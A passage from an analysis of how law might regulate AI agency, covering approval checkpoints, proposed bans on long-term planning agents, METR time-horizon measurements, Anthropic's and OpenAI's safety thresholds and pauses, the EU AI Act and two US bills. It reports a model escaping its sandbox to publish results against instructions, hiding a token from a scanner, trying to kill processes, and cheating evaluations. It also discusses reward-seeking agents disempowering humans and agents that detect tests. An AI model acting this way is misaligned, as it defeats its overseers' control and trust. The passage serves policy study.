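| A, text only | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, sealed sandbox | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| C, read-only web and helpers | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| D, outside systems | Restricted | Allowed with 41 approvals | Restricted, even with approvals |

The hourly stop follows most directly from the idea that autonomy means independence from human decisions, but it gives the worst result because it interrupts A, where the chemist would have only a half-finished chain of thought to approve. To exempt A, the rule has to specify what people must approve, which requires a list of tools or irreversible effects. Human approval therefore works better as a condition attached to one of those lines than as a line by itself.

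Approving each outside change gives better results, but the chemist would have to answer 41 requests for the 40 emails and one order, close to the number after which testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. She would do better to review the drafts and the order together on Monday morning, using the write staging that Safin and Balta describe.

The rule does only moderately well at classifying a system before it runs. An inspector can read a scaffold's permission settings in advance, but a Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke during the session. If an agent decides for itself when to ask for approval, the number of checkpoints also depends on the model. Anthropic concludes that people can't fully determine how much autonomy an agent will have from tests before release.

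People can easily avoid checkpoints, and many already do. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As with a limit on actions, someone could satisfy the rule by clicking without reading, and the logs would show a human decision every time.

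Outsiders can easily check whether and when someone clicked to approve. To check that the person was paying attention, an inspector could copy the vendor's method of occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous. Few regulators would have the access to do this, because the requests appear in the deployer's own software, but a law could require companies to run such tests and report the results.

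A rule based only on whether there is a checkpoint would restrict a low-risk agent that watches servers all night, but permit an agent that moves sodium after a technician clicks "approve" without reading. A rule that named a few decisions, such as purchases above a certain value or any movement of reactive chemicals, would treat both cases more sensibly, but the people writing it would need to know in advance which decisions are dangerous.

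## Setting a limit on how long a task the system can pursue

Requiring a person to sign off on a list of decisions works only if whoever writes the list foresees the dangerous ones. A system that plans months ahead could reach a bad result through decisions nobody thought to list. Some researchers would therefore restrict the pursuit of long-term goals, and the best-known proposal would ban building the most capable systems that pursue them.

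### The case against long-term planning agents

The proposal comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It targets what they call long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans. Such an agent prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

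In the drug company, such an agent would estimate how many useful molecules each of two plans for the next six months would yield, and pick the better plan. A program that only imitates chemists would write whatever a chemist would probably write next. The definition includes no condition about tools or approvals, so an agent that asked permission for every purchase would still meet the definition if it chose its requests for their effect six months later.

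Cohen and colleagues worry most about agents trained by reinforcement learning. If a system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove those people from control. In a September 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen argued that very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be very good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward means eliminating threats to it, including anyone who could switch the system off.

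A longer version, from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, depends on these assumptions about the agent:

1. It can form and test hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information whenever the information is worth the cost.
3. It can't rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring it a high reward.
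4. Experimenting with that channel is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, so a mind shaped by reward does not always end up wanting the reward signal itself. Cohen accepts that the assumption is much less plausible for humans, but replies that nobody understands what in human development makes people refuse. He adds that a learner that considers different possible sources of its reward would perform better in a complicated world, so training would tend to favour such learners.

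He also grants that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he objects that nobody knows how to build one on purpose.

### Why passing a test would prove little

Cohen and colleagues think that testing before sale, the usual way to regulate a dangerous product, fails for a sufficiently capable planning agent. The test would have to reveal whether the agent escapes human control when it gets the chance. If the chance is real, the agent may escape, but if it is fake, the agent may recognize the test and behave well. Osogami also worries that an agent could detect a test in this way.

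The method would also appear to work for years, because it would fool weaker agents. Researchers would publish hundreds of papers on its success, but in Cohen's view those results would not show how the first agent to recognise the test would behave. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a research fellow, presents the article as a response to systems nobody can test safely.

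*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) starts from a similar point but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Because nobody can assume that agents are safe, it recommends mandatory tests before release, tied to standard levels of agency, and lower limits on agency in sensitive fields. A drug company's agent might then have wide freedom to search the literature but very little to handle toxic compounds.

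The two proposals conflict only over agents able to recognise a test and escape. A law could require tests for agents below that level of ability and impose the ban above it. But someone must find the level, and the obvious way is to test what agents can do. An agent that knows the consequences could deliberately fail those tests.

### The ban and the control of ingredients

Cohen and colleagues would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would have to report on those resources, so a regulator could learn who could build such an agent before anyone had done it.

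In the interview, Cohen said a government could write the definition into law and list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control. It would then estimate the computing power and type of training needed to produce them, and prohibit planners above that level. He gave no firm figure for computing power, but said the safe level might turn out to be "10 to the 30 something" operations. He called the measure crude.

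Controlling the ingredients of a planner makes sense because a harmless model can be one of them. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since even very good imitation would make them only about as competent as the people they copy. But he thinks someone could plausibly retrain a strong imitator towards a different objective and bring out abilities far beyond a human's. A regulator that ignored the imitator would then notice the planner only after the retraining.

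For other countries, he suggested restricting access to the resources or signing treaties that include a way to check compliance. As smaller steps, he mentioned export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests. He expects the ban to stop some agents that would have been safe, and doubts that anyone can define the dangerous ones precisely. He said governments should relax the rules when the science improves.

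Later developments make the proposal harder to apply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that such rules assume that the scale of pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, drives capability. Regulators can track this scaling because it needs scarce chips and energy. Osogami's objection to compute thresholds also applies here, since agents do much of their planning while in use.

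The exemption for imitators has also become less useful. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on long tasks central to their work, so few leading models would now qualify as pure imitators.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, keeps the concern about planning and proposes narrow systems as a way to continue getting scientific help. AI that can plan far ahead is particularly dangerous because a plan to take control of humanity would presumably be complex and take a long time. A narrow system that predicts protein structures can outperform general systems in its own field without knowing how to hack or persuade. The biotech company could use one for part of its question, though the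 system would not read the literature or write the report. The paper warns that narrow systems with complementary skills might still collude if they were agents that tried to preserve themselves.

### Four lengths that people confuse

"Long" in the definition refers to how far ahead a plan's results matter. People often use other lengths in its place:

- **Reasoning time** is how long a model spends on its chain of thought before it answers.
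- **Running time** is how long the whole system works, including waiting for tools, without a person stepping in.
- **Human time** is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. METR's time horizon uses this one.
- **Objective horizon** is how far ahead the results lie that count in the model's training.

How long a system runs can easily differ from how long its work would take a person. The search program that solved the swap puzzles in Guo and colleagues' study took under a tenth of a second to do work that would take a person much longer. An agent that watches servers can run for a month, although each check would take a person a minute.

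Cohen has designed an agent with a short objective horizon. It talks with one person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the person presses the button to open the door. The agent might understand how its words will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. It could reason about a protein for ten hours without being a long-term planner. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for businesses that need constant contact with the outside.

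Developers can also shorten the objective horizon gradually, by discounting later rewards. A reward t steps away then counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead keeps about 0.004% of its value, while at γ = 0.9999 it keeps about 90%. One setting in the training code can therefore determine whether a model learns to pursue distant results, though it is unclear whether an outsider could confirm that setting.

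Running time depends heavily on equipment. A faster chip finishes the same work sooner, and a thousand agents working in parallel can do in an hour what one does in six weeks. A limit based on how long the task would take a person avoids this problem, which is one reason a legislator might prefer it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the evaluation organisation that later reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, produces the best-known figures. It records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR calculates each model's success rate on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

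The approach lets METR put very weak and very strong models on one chart. The original suite combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set of 66 fragments of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and another of tasks on which most experts can make progress given eight hours.

The curve can be written as

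p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and, to keep the numbers round, let β be 1. The model completes half of the eight-hour tasks, 80% of the two-hour tasks and 99% of the five-minute tasks.

It also completes one in 11 tasks that take a person 80 hours. If someone started 30 copies on such a task and each succeeded or failed independently, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a model with a time horizon of eight hours can sometimes complete much longer tasks.

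The 50% point is also a weak measure of reliability. A company deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised would care more about the 80% or 99% figure, while a regulator worried about one successful attack might care about the 9% figure.

### Eight hours as a legal limit

Suppose a law prohibited the release of any model with a 50% time horizon above eight hours, roughly one working day. METR's January 2026 table put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (five hours and 20 minutes), which is under the limit, but the interval around that estimate ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the true figure could have been under three hours or over 12.

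Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for it, with an interval from five to 66 hours. Both models would fail if developers had to prove that a model was under the limit, and both would pass if the regulator had to prove that it was over. Who bears the burden of proof would therefore decide more cases than the limit itself.

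METR researcher David Rein wrote that METR means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy". The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to determine the upper end of the estimate.

Cheating adds a second source of doubt. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model got a passing score by cheating. All three are above eight hours, so the imaginary law would treat Sol the same way in each case. With a limit of 40 hours, the model's legal status would depend on how those runs were counted. METR had also said in May that it considered values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, and only the 11.3-hour figure is below that.

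Difficulty does not rise evenly with hours either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Without that assumption, Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes, and rises at close to a steady rate elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit of 10 minutes would have separated models that hardly differed in ability. Eight hours is outside that range, so this problem does not affect it much.

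A larger difficulty is that the tasks resemble only some kinds of work. Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledges:

- Software scores every task automatically, so the tasks leave little room for judgement.
- No task involves dealing with other agents.
- Few tasks require economy with a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a mistake.

Witkin also argues that the scale is based on the times of a small, biased sample of people. Set-up D in the drug question has what the tasks leave out, including suppliers, a budget and orders that can't be taken back. A model's horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how far it would get with the drug project.

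In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

If Naam is right, an eight-hour limit on the benchmark would restrict models that can't yet do a day's messy work. But some dangerous work isn't messy, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded. Developers can train models much more easily on tasks with quick, clear results than on tasks that need judgement, so a benchmark of checkable tasks may overstate a model's skill at managing research and still give a fair idea of its skill at hacking.

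METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

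The longer tasks should let METR measure beyond 16 hours. They also weaken the idea of a single horizon, because a model could far exceed the limit on code while remaining well below it on research design. A law would have to specify the kind of task as well as the number of hours.

Any fixed limit would go out of date quickly. The original chart showed task lengths doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model family at one hour would reach eight hours in a year and 64 hours in two. If a legislature took two years to pass an eight-hour limit, every leading model could already exceed it on the day it came into force.

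### What happened to Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic has tried a threshold of this kind. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve, included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic was meant to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, and to work out what the next dangers would be, but it was not obliged to stop.

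This was a gentler use of task length than a ban, and the wide range suited a noisy measurement, but it did not stay useful for long. By METR's figures, the best models went from tasks of about three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, crossing most of the range in half a year.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. By November, the dispute was about a different threshold, "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR had investigated how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its work, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and the policy together and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

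A threshold based on acceleration is closer to what the company fears because it concerns the models' effect rather than their score on a set of tasks, but it is harder for outsiders to check. METR needed months of deep access to the company, and the published report left out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions because Anthropic redacted them.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

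OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the fullest account of a developer withdrawing a system because of how it behaved on long tasks. The system was a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When OpenAI let some employees use the model under monitoring, it did things that the company's tests before deployment had not revealed.

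In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's own instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission.

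OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and the next six record-setting entries all cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, produced one of them.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

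OpenAI drew a conclusion close to Osogami's, that checking one action at a time is not enough for a system that may work for hours, days or weeks. It paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions, since its models had become worse at this over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of the work and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
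- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI didn't say what share. A replay also doesn't always lead the model to repeat the same behaviour. The company judged the missed actions to be minor. In one, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

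The case supports Cohen and colleagues on one point, since tests before deployment missed the behaviour. It is weaker evidence for a ban, because the model explained its workaround in a comment to the user, and OpenAI caught the behaviour, changed the model and brought it back. Their argument is about an agent that hides its intentions and needs only one chance, and this case tells us little about such an agent. The case also does not show that OpenAI would catch every incident, given the Hugging Face breach that same month.

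OpenAI paused access because of what the model had done, not how long it had worked. It restored access after changing the monitoring, and the model could still work for just as long.

### Ten hours on the drug question

The biotech company's four arrangements each use the same model for ten hours, which is a problem for every version of a length limit.

| Limit | A, text only | B, sealed sandbox | C, read-only web and helpers | D, outside systems |
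|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of reasoning | Stopped | Allowed if simulations fill two hours | Allowed if searches fill two hours | Allowed if waiting for replies fills two hours |
| Eight hours of running time | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, perhaps after the order has gone out |
| Eight-hour time horizon for the model | Same as D | Same as D | Same as D | Depends on the model |
| Ban on capable long-term planners | Same as D | Same as D | Same as D | Depends on the model |

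A limit on reasoning time has the worst result, because it can stop the model that only writes and allow the one that spends money. A limit on running time treats all four alike and takes effect too late to prevent many harms. For example, OpenAI's model got out of its sandbox in one hour.

The horizon limit and the planner ban both apply to the model itself, so they can't distinguish between ways of using it. The people who proposed the ban intend this. They think a capable enough planner is dangerous even in a sealed room, and would not accept set-up A as safe if its model were such a planner. Someone who wants to keep long reasoning available and restrict only its use in the world has no reason to choose a horizon limit, because it would rule out the chemist's report as well as the agent that emails suppliers.

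A horizon limit has the advantage that an evaluator can apply it before release, whereas a timer acts only during a run. However, it requires timing people on tasks for comparison, which becomes more expensive as models improve. Timing three experts on each of 50 tasks that take 80 hours would use 12,000 hours of skilled work to update the scale once. A developer would also have to guess whether a regulator will call a model's horizon "long", whereas under the planner ban it knows what objective it is training the model on.

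Developers could stay under a horizon limit without making their products less capable. As with a limit on actions, a scaffold can split the work, for example by turning a six-week project into 30 one-day tasks. A developer could also put little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, and report the resulting low score. An outside evaluator with its own access to the model could catch this by trying harder, but the developer would still know the model better. After release, customers can write better scaffolds that raise the effective horizon above the one originally measured.

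The limit also misses some dangerous short tasks. Moving a container of sodium takes a technician a few minutes, so a model with a very short horizon could do it and cause a fire. A model with a horizon of several days might only prove theorems. Because the measurement is so noisy, it works better as a first filter, the role Heim and Koessler give thresholds, than as a prohibition. Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint worked roughly as a filter, but would have needed raising within about a year.

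## Regulating capability and harm without any such line

A legislature could regulate AI without defining agency. It could regulate every system that is powerful enough, or hold someone responsible for particular harms, whether the system acts or only reasons. The EU's AI Act largely works this way, and so do two bills that members of the US Congress introduced in 2026.

### Why a category for agents might do harm

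Definitions of technology go out of date quickly. If a 2023 law had put duties on agents and exempted chatbots, by 2025 the exemption would have covered one of the most widely used agents in the world, because OpenAI's reasoning models could by then use every tool in ChatGPT. Political vocabulary also changes. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, President Trump said in September 2026 that he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The next day, two legislators unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, using the word in a much narrower sense.

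If duties depend on a category, developers also know where those duties end. A company could bundle its tool calls, split a project into short tasks or add an undo button, and each change might move the product across the line without making it safer. A duty that depends on the model's capability stays the same whichever scaffold the company builds around the model. An exemption for non-agents might lead people to think that text is safe, although a model with no tools could still explain how to make a toxic gas.

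Existing rules already cover much of what agents do. If the drug company's agent orders a controlled chemical, the supplier's licensing duties apply whether a chemist or a model filled in the form. Air Canada had to compensate its customer even though no special law covered chatbots. General definitions of AI often include agents. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) counts systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight" as one of several kinds of artificial intelligence.

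Governments have endorsed a broader version of this argument. In September 2026, all 20 members of the G20 backed principles that advise against new regulatory bodies for AI and favour existing rules for each sector, according to the news site Forkast. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who co-hosted the meeting, said policymakers should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The principles cover AI as a whole, so they support the argument about agents only by extension.

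Existing law probably does leave gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review, describes two bills that would create grounds for suing the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Their sponsors presumably doubt that current law is enough. But a loose definition is less of a problem in a liability bill than in a ban. If a court decides that the software was not an "agent", the victim may have other claims. Under a ban, a developer needs to know whether the software would count as an agent before building it.

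### How the EU covers agents without defining them

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that the boundary between agents and other AI is blurry, but considers the Act's definitions of AI systems (Article 3(1)) and general-purpose models (Article 3(63)) sufficient to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks. It also counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface.

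The rules for systems depend mostly on use. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Since August 2026 it has also required transparency from agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents with high-risk uses will face more requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. In the drug question, the transparency rules could apply to the report in A as well as to the emails in D. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not the search for drug molecules, so few duties would probably apply to D but not to A.

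Autonomy matters more in the rules for models. A general-purpose model can incur the extra duties for systemic risk by passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of that annex covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The Commission says such factors "can be decisive". It could therefore designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations because the model worked unusually well as an agent.

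The Commission's page names no model that it has designated on this ground, and it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

Point (e) avoids a cutoff by making autonomy one of many considerations, including the number of users, so a developer can't tell in advance how much autonomy would change the decision. The criterion also treats access to tools as a property of the model, though customers often control that access. Designation changes the provider's duties for the model as a whole. The provider must manage risks, including those from agentic use, but designation does not itself make set-up A lawful and set-up D unlawful.

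### Two bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a temporary pause and a permanent ban, which have different triggers.

The House bill's pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a figure that a secretary of AI would adjust every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that developers would also need government authorisation to develop or distribute these models, and approval before deployment.

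The permanent ban depends on capability, and its wording changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A prosecutor could plausibly argue that today's best models meet the earlier wording. The later wording leaves more room for doubt, and the press release doesn't explain which domains count or how anyone would measure them.

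The ban also covers any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the capability to "plan and execute" such an outcome, the closest the definition comes to mentioning agency.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Taken literally, the capacity to deceive would cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request. Crowell & Moring's review also mentions accelerating AI research, accessing secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Unlike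 the sponsors, the firm presents these as part of the definition of superintelligence.

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), imposes a much lighter duty. Proposed by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, it would make companies keep the technical ability to stop their systems and cut off users. It applies if the computing used to develop a system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Autonomy appears in only one of the bill's two definitions of an AI system, so a system need not act on its own to qualify.

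The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to slow or shut down a system after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
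- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any damage. No incident counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power. A draft with the same exclusion dates from 13 July, before the disclosure, which may explain why the bill seems not to cover such a breach.

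A lawyer could argue the opposite. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But it does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to do well in the evaluation. The bill would let DHS update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but not the definition of an incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Role of autonomy |
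|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or designation | Risk management duties | One factor in designation |
| Ban Act, pause | 10^25 operations | No training, changes or new releases until federal rules exist | None |
| Ban Act, permanent ban | Superhuman in most domains, or able to disempower humanity | Nobody may develop or deploy it | Implied by "plan and execute" |
| Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing and $500 million of revenue | An off switch, and shutdown orders after incidents | None in practice |

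Neither bill had become law by late November 2026, and the Ban Act was in committee in both chambers that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce both bills. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump could veto either bill, and The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

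### Whether reasoning and action need different rules

The pause would stop a developer from training a chemistry-focused model with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the developer planned to sell it only as a text service, just as it would stop a project to build an autonomous hacker. Because its trigger ignores agency, the pause can't carry out a policy of advancing reasoning while withholding agents.

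Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. During the pause, those breakthroughs would have to come from models already on the market or from systems trained below the threshold. A narrow system that predicts protein structures could probably continue. But if the ban on fine-tuning is as broad as The Standard describes, it would stop developers from training an existing model to refuse dangerous requests or to use its tools more cautiously.

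A legislator could narrow the pause to models above 10^25 operations that developers have also trained to use tools. That second condition would bring back the agency line and its difficulties. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, already mixes the two approaches. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, reports that it pairs a threshold of 10^26 operations with a definition of superintelligence that includes long-term autonomous operation. Applying that definition would require someone to decide what "long-term" means.

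Supporters of capability rules can reply that the policy of advancing reasoning is a mistake, because the most dangerous thing a model produces may be text. If a model in set-up A worked out how to make a pathogen more contagious, it would have done the part of the work that most people can't do. The Ban Act's rule on weapons would cover that model, but a rule about agents would not.

Better reasoning may also speed up AI development. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A text-only model could design better training methods that human engineers might use to build stronger agents. If the main danger is the pace of progress, keeping the model away from tools achieves little.

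People who want lighter regulation can reject the policy for the opposite reason. A model that can run its own simulations is more useful than one that can't, so holding back agents gives up useful work, including work that would do no harm. These critics would rather punish harm when it occurs.

The argument about pathogens shows that a line around agency would be insufficient, but such a line could still be useful. A person who gets a recipe from a model has to buy the materials and do the laboratory work, and suppliers or the police may stop them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without needing a person to carry out the attack, and the same models could not have done so if they had been limited to text. A law could require all strong models to be tested for help with weapons and add stricter controls for those with access to outside systems.

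The argument about AI progress is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what the model can access. Its strength depends on how much of AI research is coming up with ideas and how much is running experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a text-only model would speed up research much less than an agent that runs them.

### The four tests

Compute does well on timing, but the amount of compute a dollar threshold corresponds to changes with prices. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million, the Kill Switch Act's threshold, buys 40 million hours, or 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the Ban Act's threshold. If the rental price halves, the Kill Switch Act's threshold doubles to 1.2 × 10^26 operations without any decision by Congress.

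The revenue condition takes effect too late. A model released in March earned no revenue the year before, so on a plain reading its developer would have no duties for that model until the following January, when a newer model may have replaced it. DHS could correct this through its power to redefine covered companies.

Under a capability definition, a developer might learn only by testing a finished model that it had built something illegal, and a model that recognised the tests could hide what it can do. A rule triggered by harm would apply only after the harm had occurred.

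These rules are hard to avoid with helper agents, bundled tool calls or restarted runs, which defeat most lines around agency, because none of these methods changes how much compute went into training. Developers can still make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs, as Osogami objects. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing also gives companies a reason to describe risky internal work as a structured test.

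Outsiders can check compute and revenue using purchase records and accounts, and the Kill Switch Act would give DHS subpoenas, audits and on-site inspections. An inspector could test an off switch by having the company use it, but it would not work on copies that customers run on their own computers. DHS would depend heavily on the companies to report incidents, which they would have to do within 15 days of learning of one.

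The two bills' coverage is poorly suited to treating A and D differently. A cheap model that moves containers of sodium would escape both, while an expensive one that only proves theorems could fall under either. How much this matters depends on what a bill requires of the models it covers. An off switch is a small burden for a text-only service, so the Kill Switch Act can reasonably be broad, and few companies earn enough to fall under it anyway. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that need closer attention, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, whereas the Ban Act uses the same figure to set which models may be trained at all.

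## Whether long reasoning is already a form of agency

A rule based on computing power or revenue treats set-ups A and D alike. Most rules that try to separate them depend on the assumption that a model can reason for ten hours without being an agent. If that assumption is wrong, developers can't advance long reasoning while holding back agency.

People in this debate use "agency" in two senses. Engineers usually mean the loop that a scaffold runs. Safety researchers more often mean the pursuit of goals, in which a system keeps steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. Everyone accepts that a model without tools can't send an email, so the dispute is mainly about goals.

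### What happens inside a long chain of thought

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, sorts the steps in a chain of thought into several types:

- **Forward reasoning:** the model applies a rule, computes a value or draws an inference.
- **Subgoal setting:** it states a smaller problem to solve first.
- **Verification:** it tests a result it already has against a known condition.
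- **Backtracking:** it abandons a failed line of reasoning and tries another.
- **Backward chaining:** it starts from the result it wants and asks what would have to be true.

In set-up A, the model might begin with the subgoal of working out the shape of the protein's binding site. It might then propose a molecule that fits, check whether it is small enough to enter a cell, find that it isn't, and try a different family of molecules. *ReasoningLens* (2026) describes software for inspecting such traces, which displays them as trees with branches for the smaller problems and loops for the checks.

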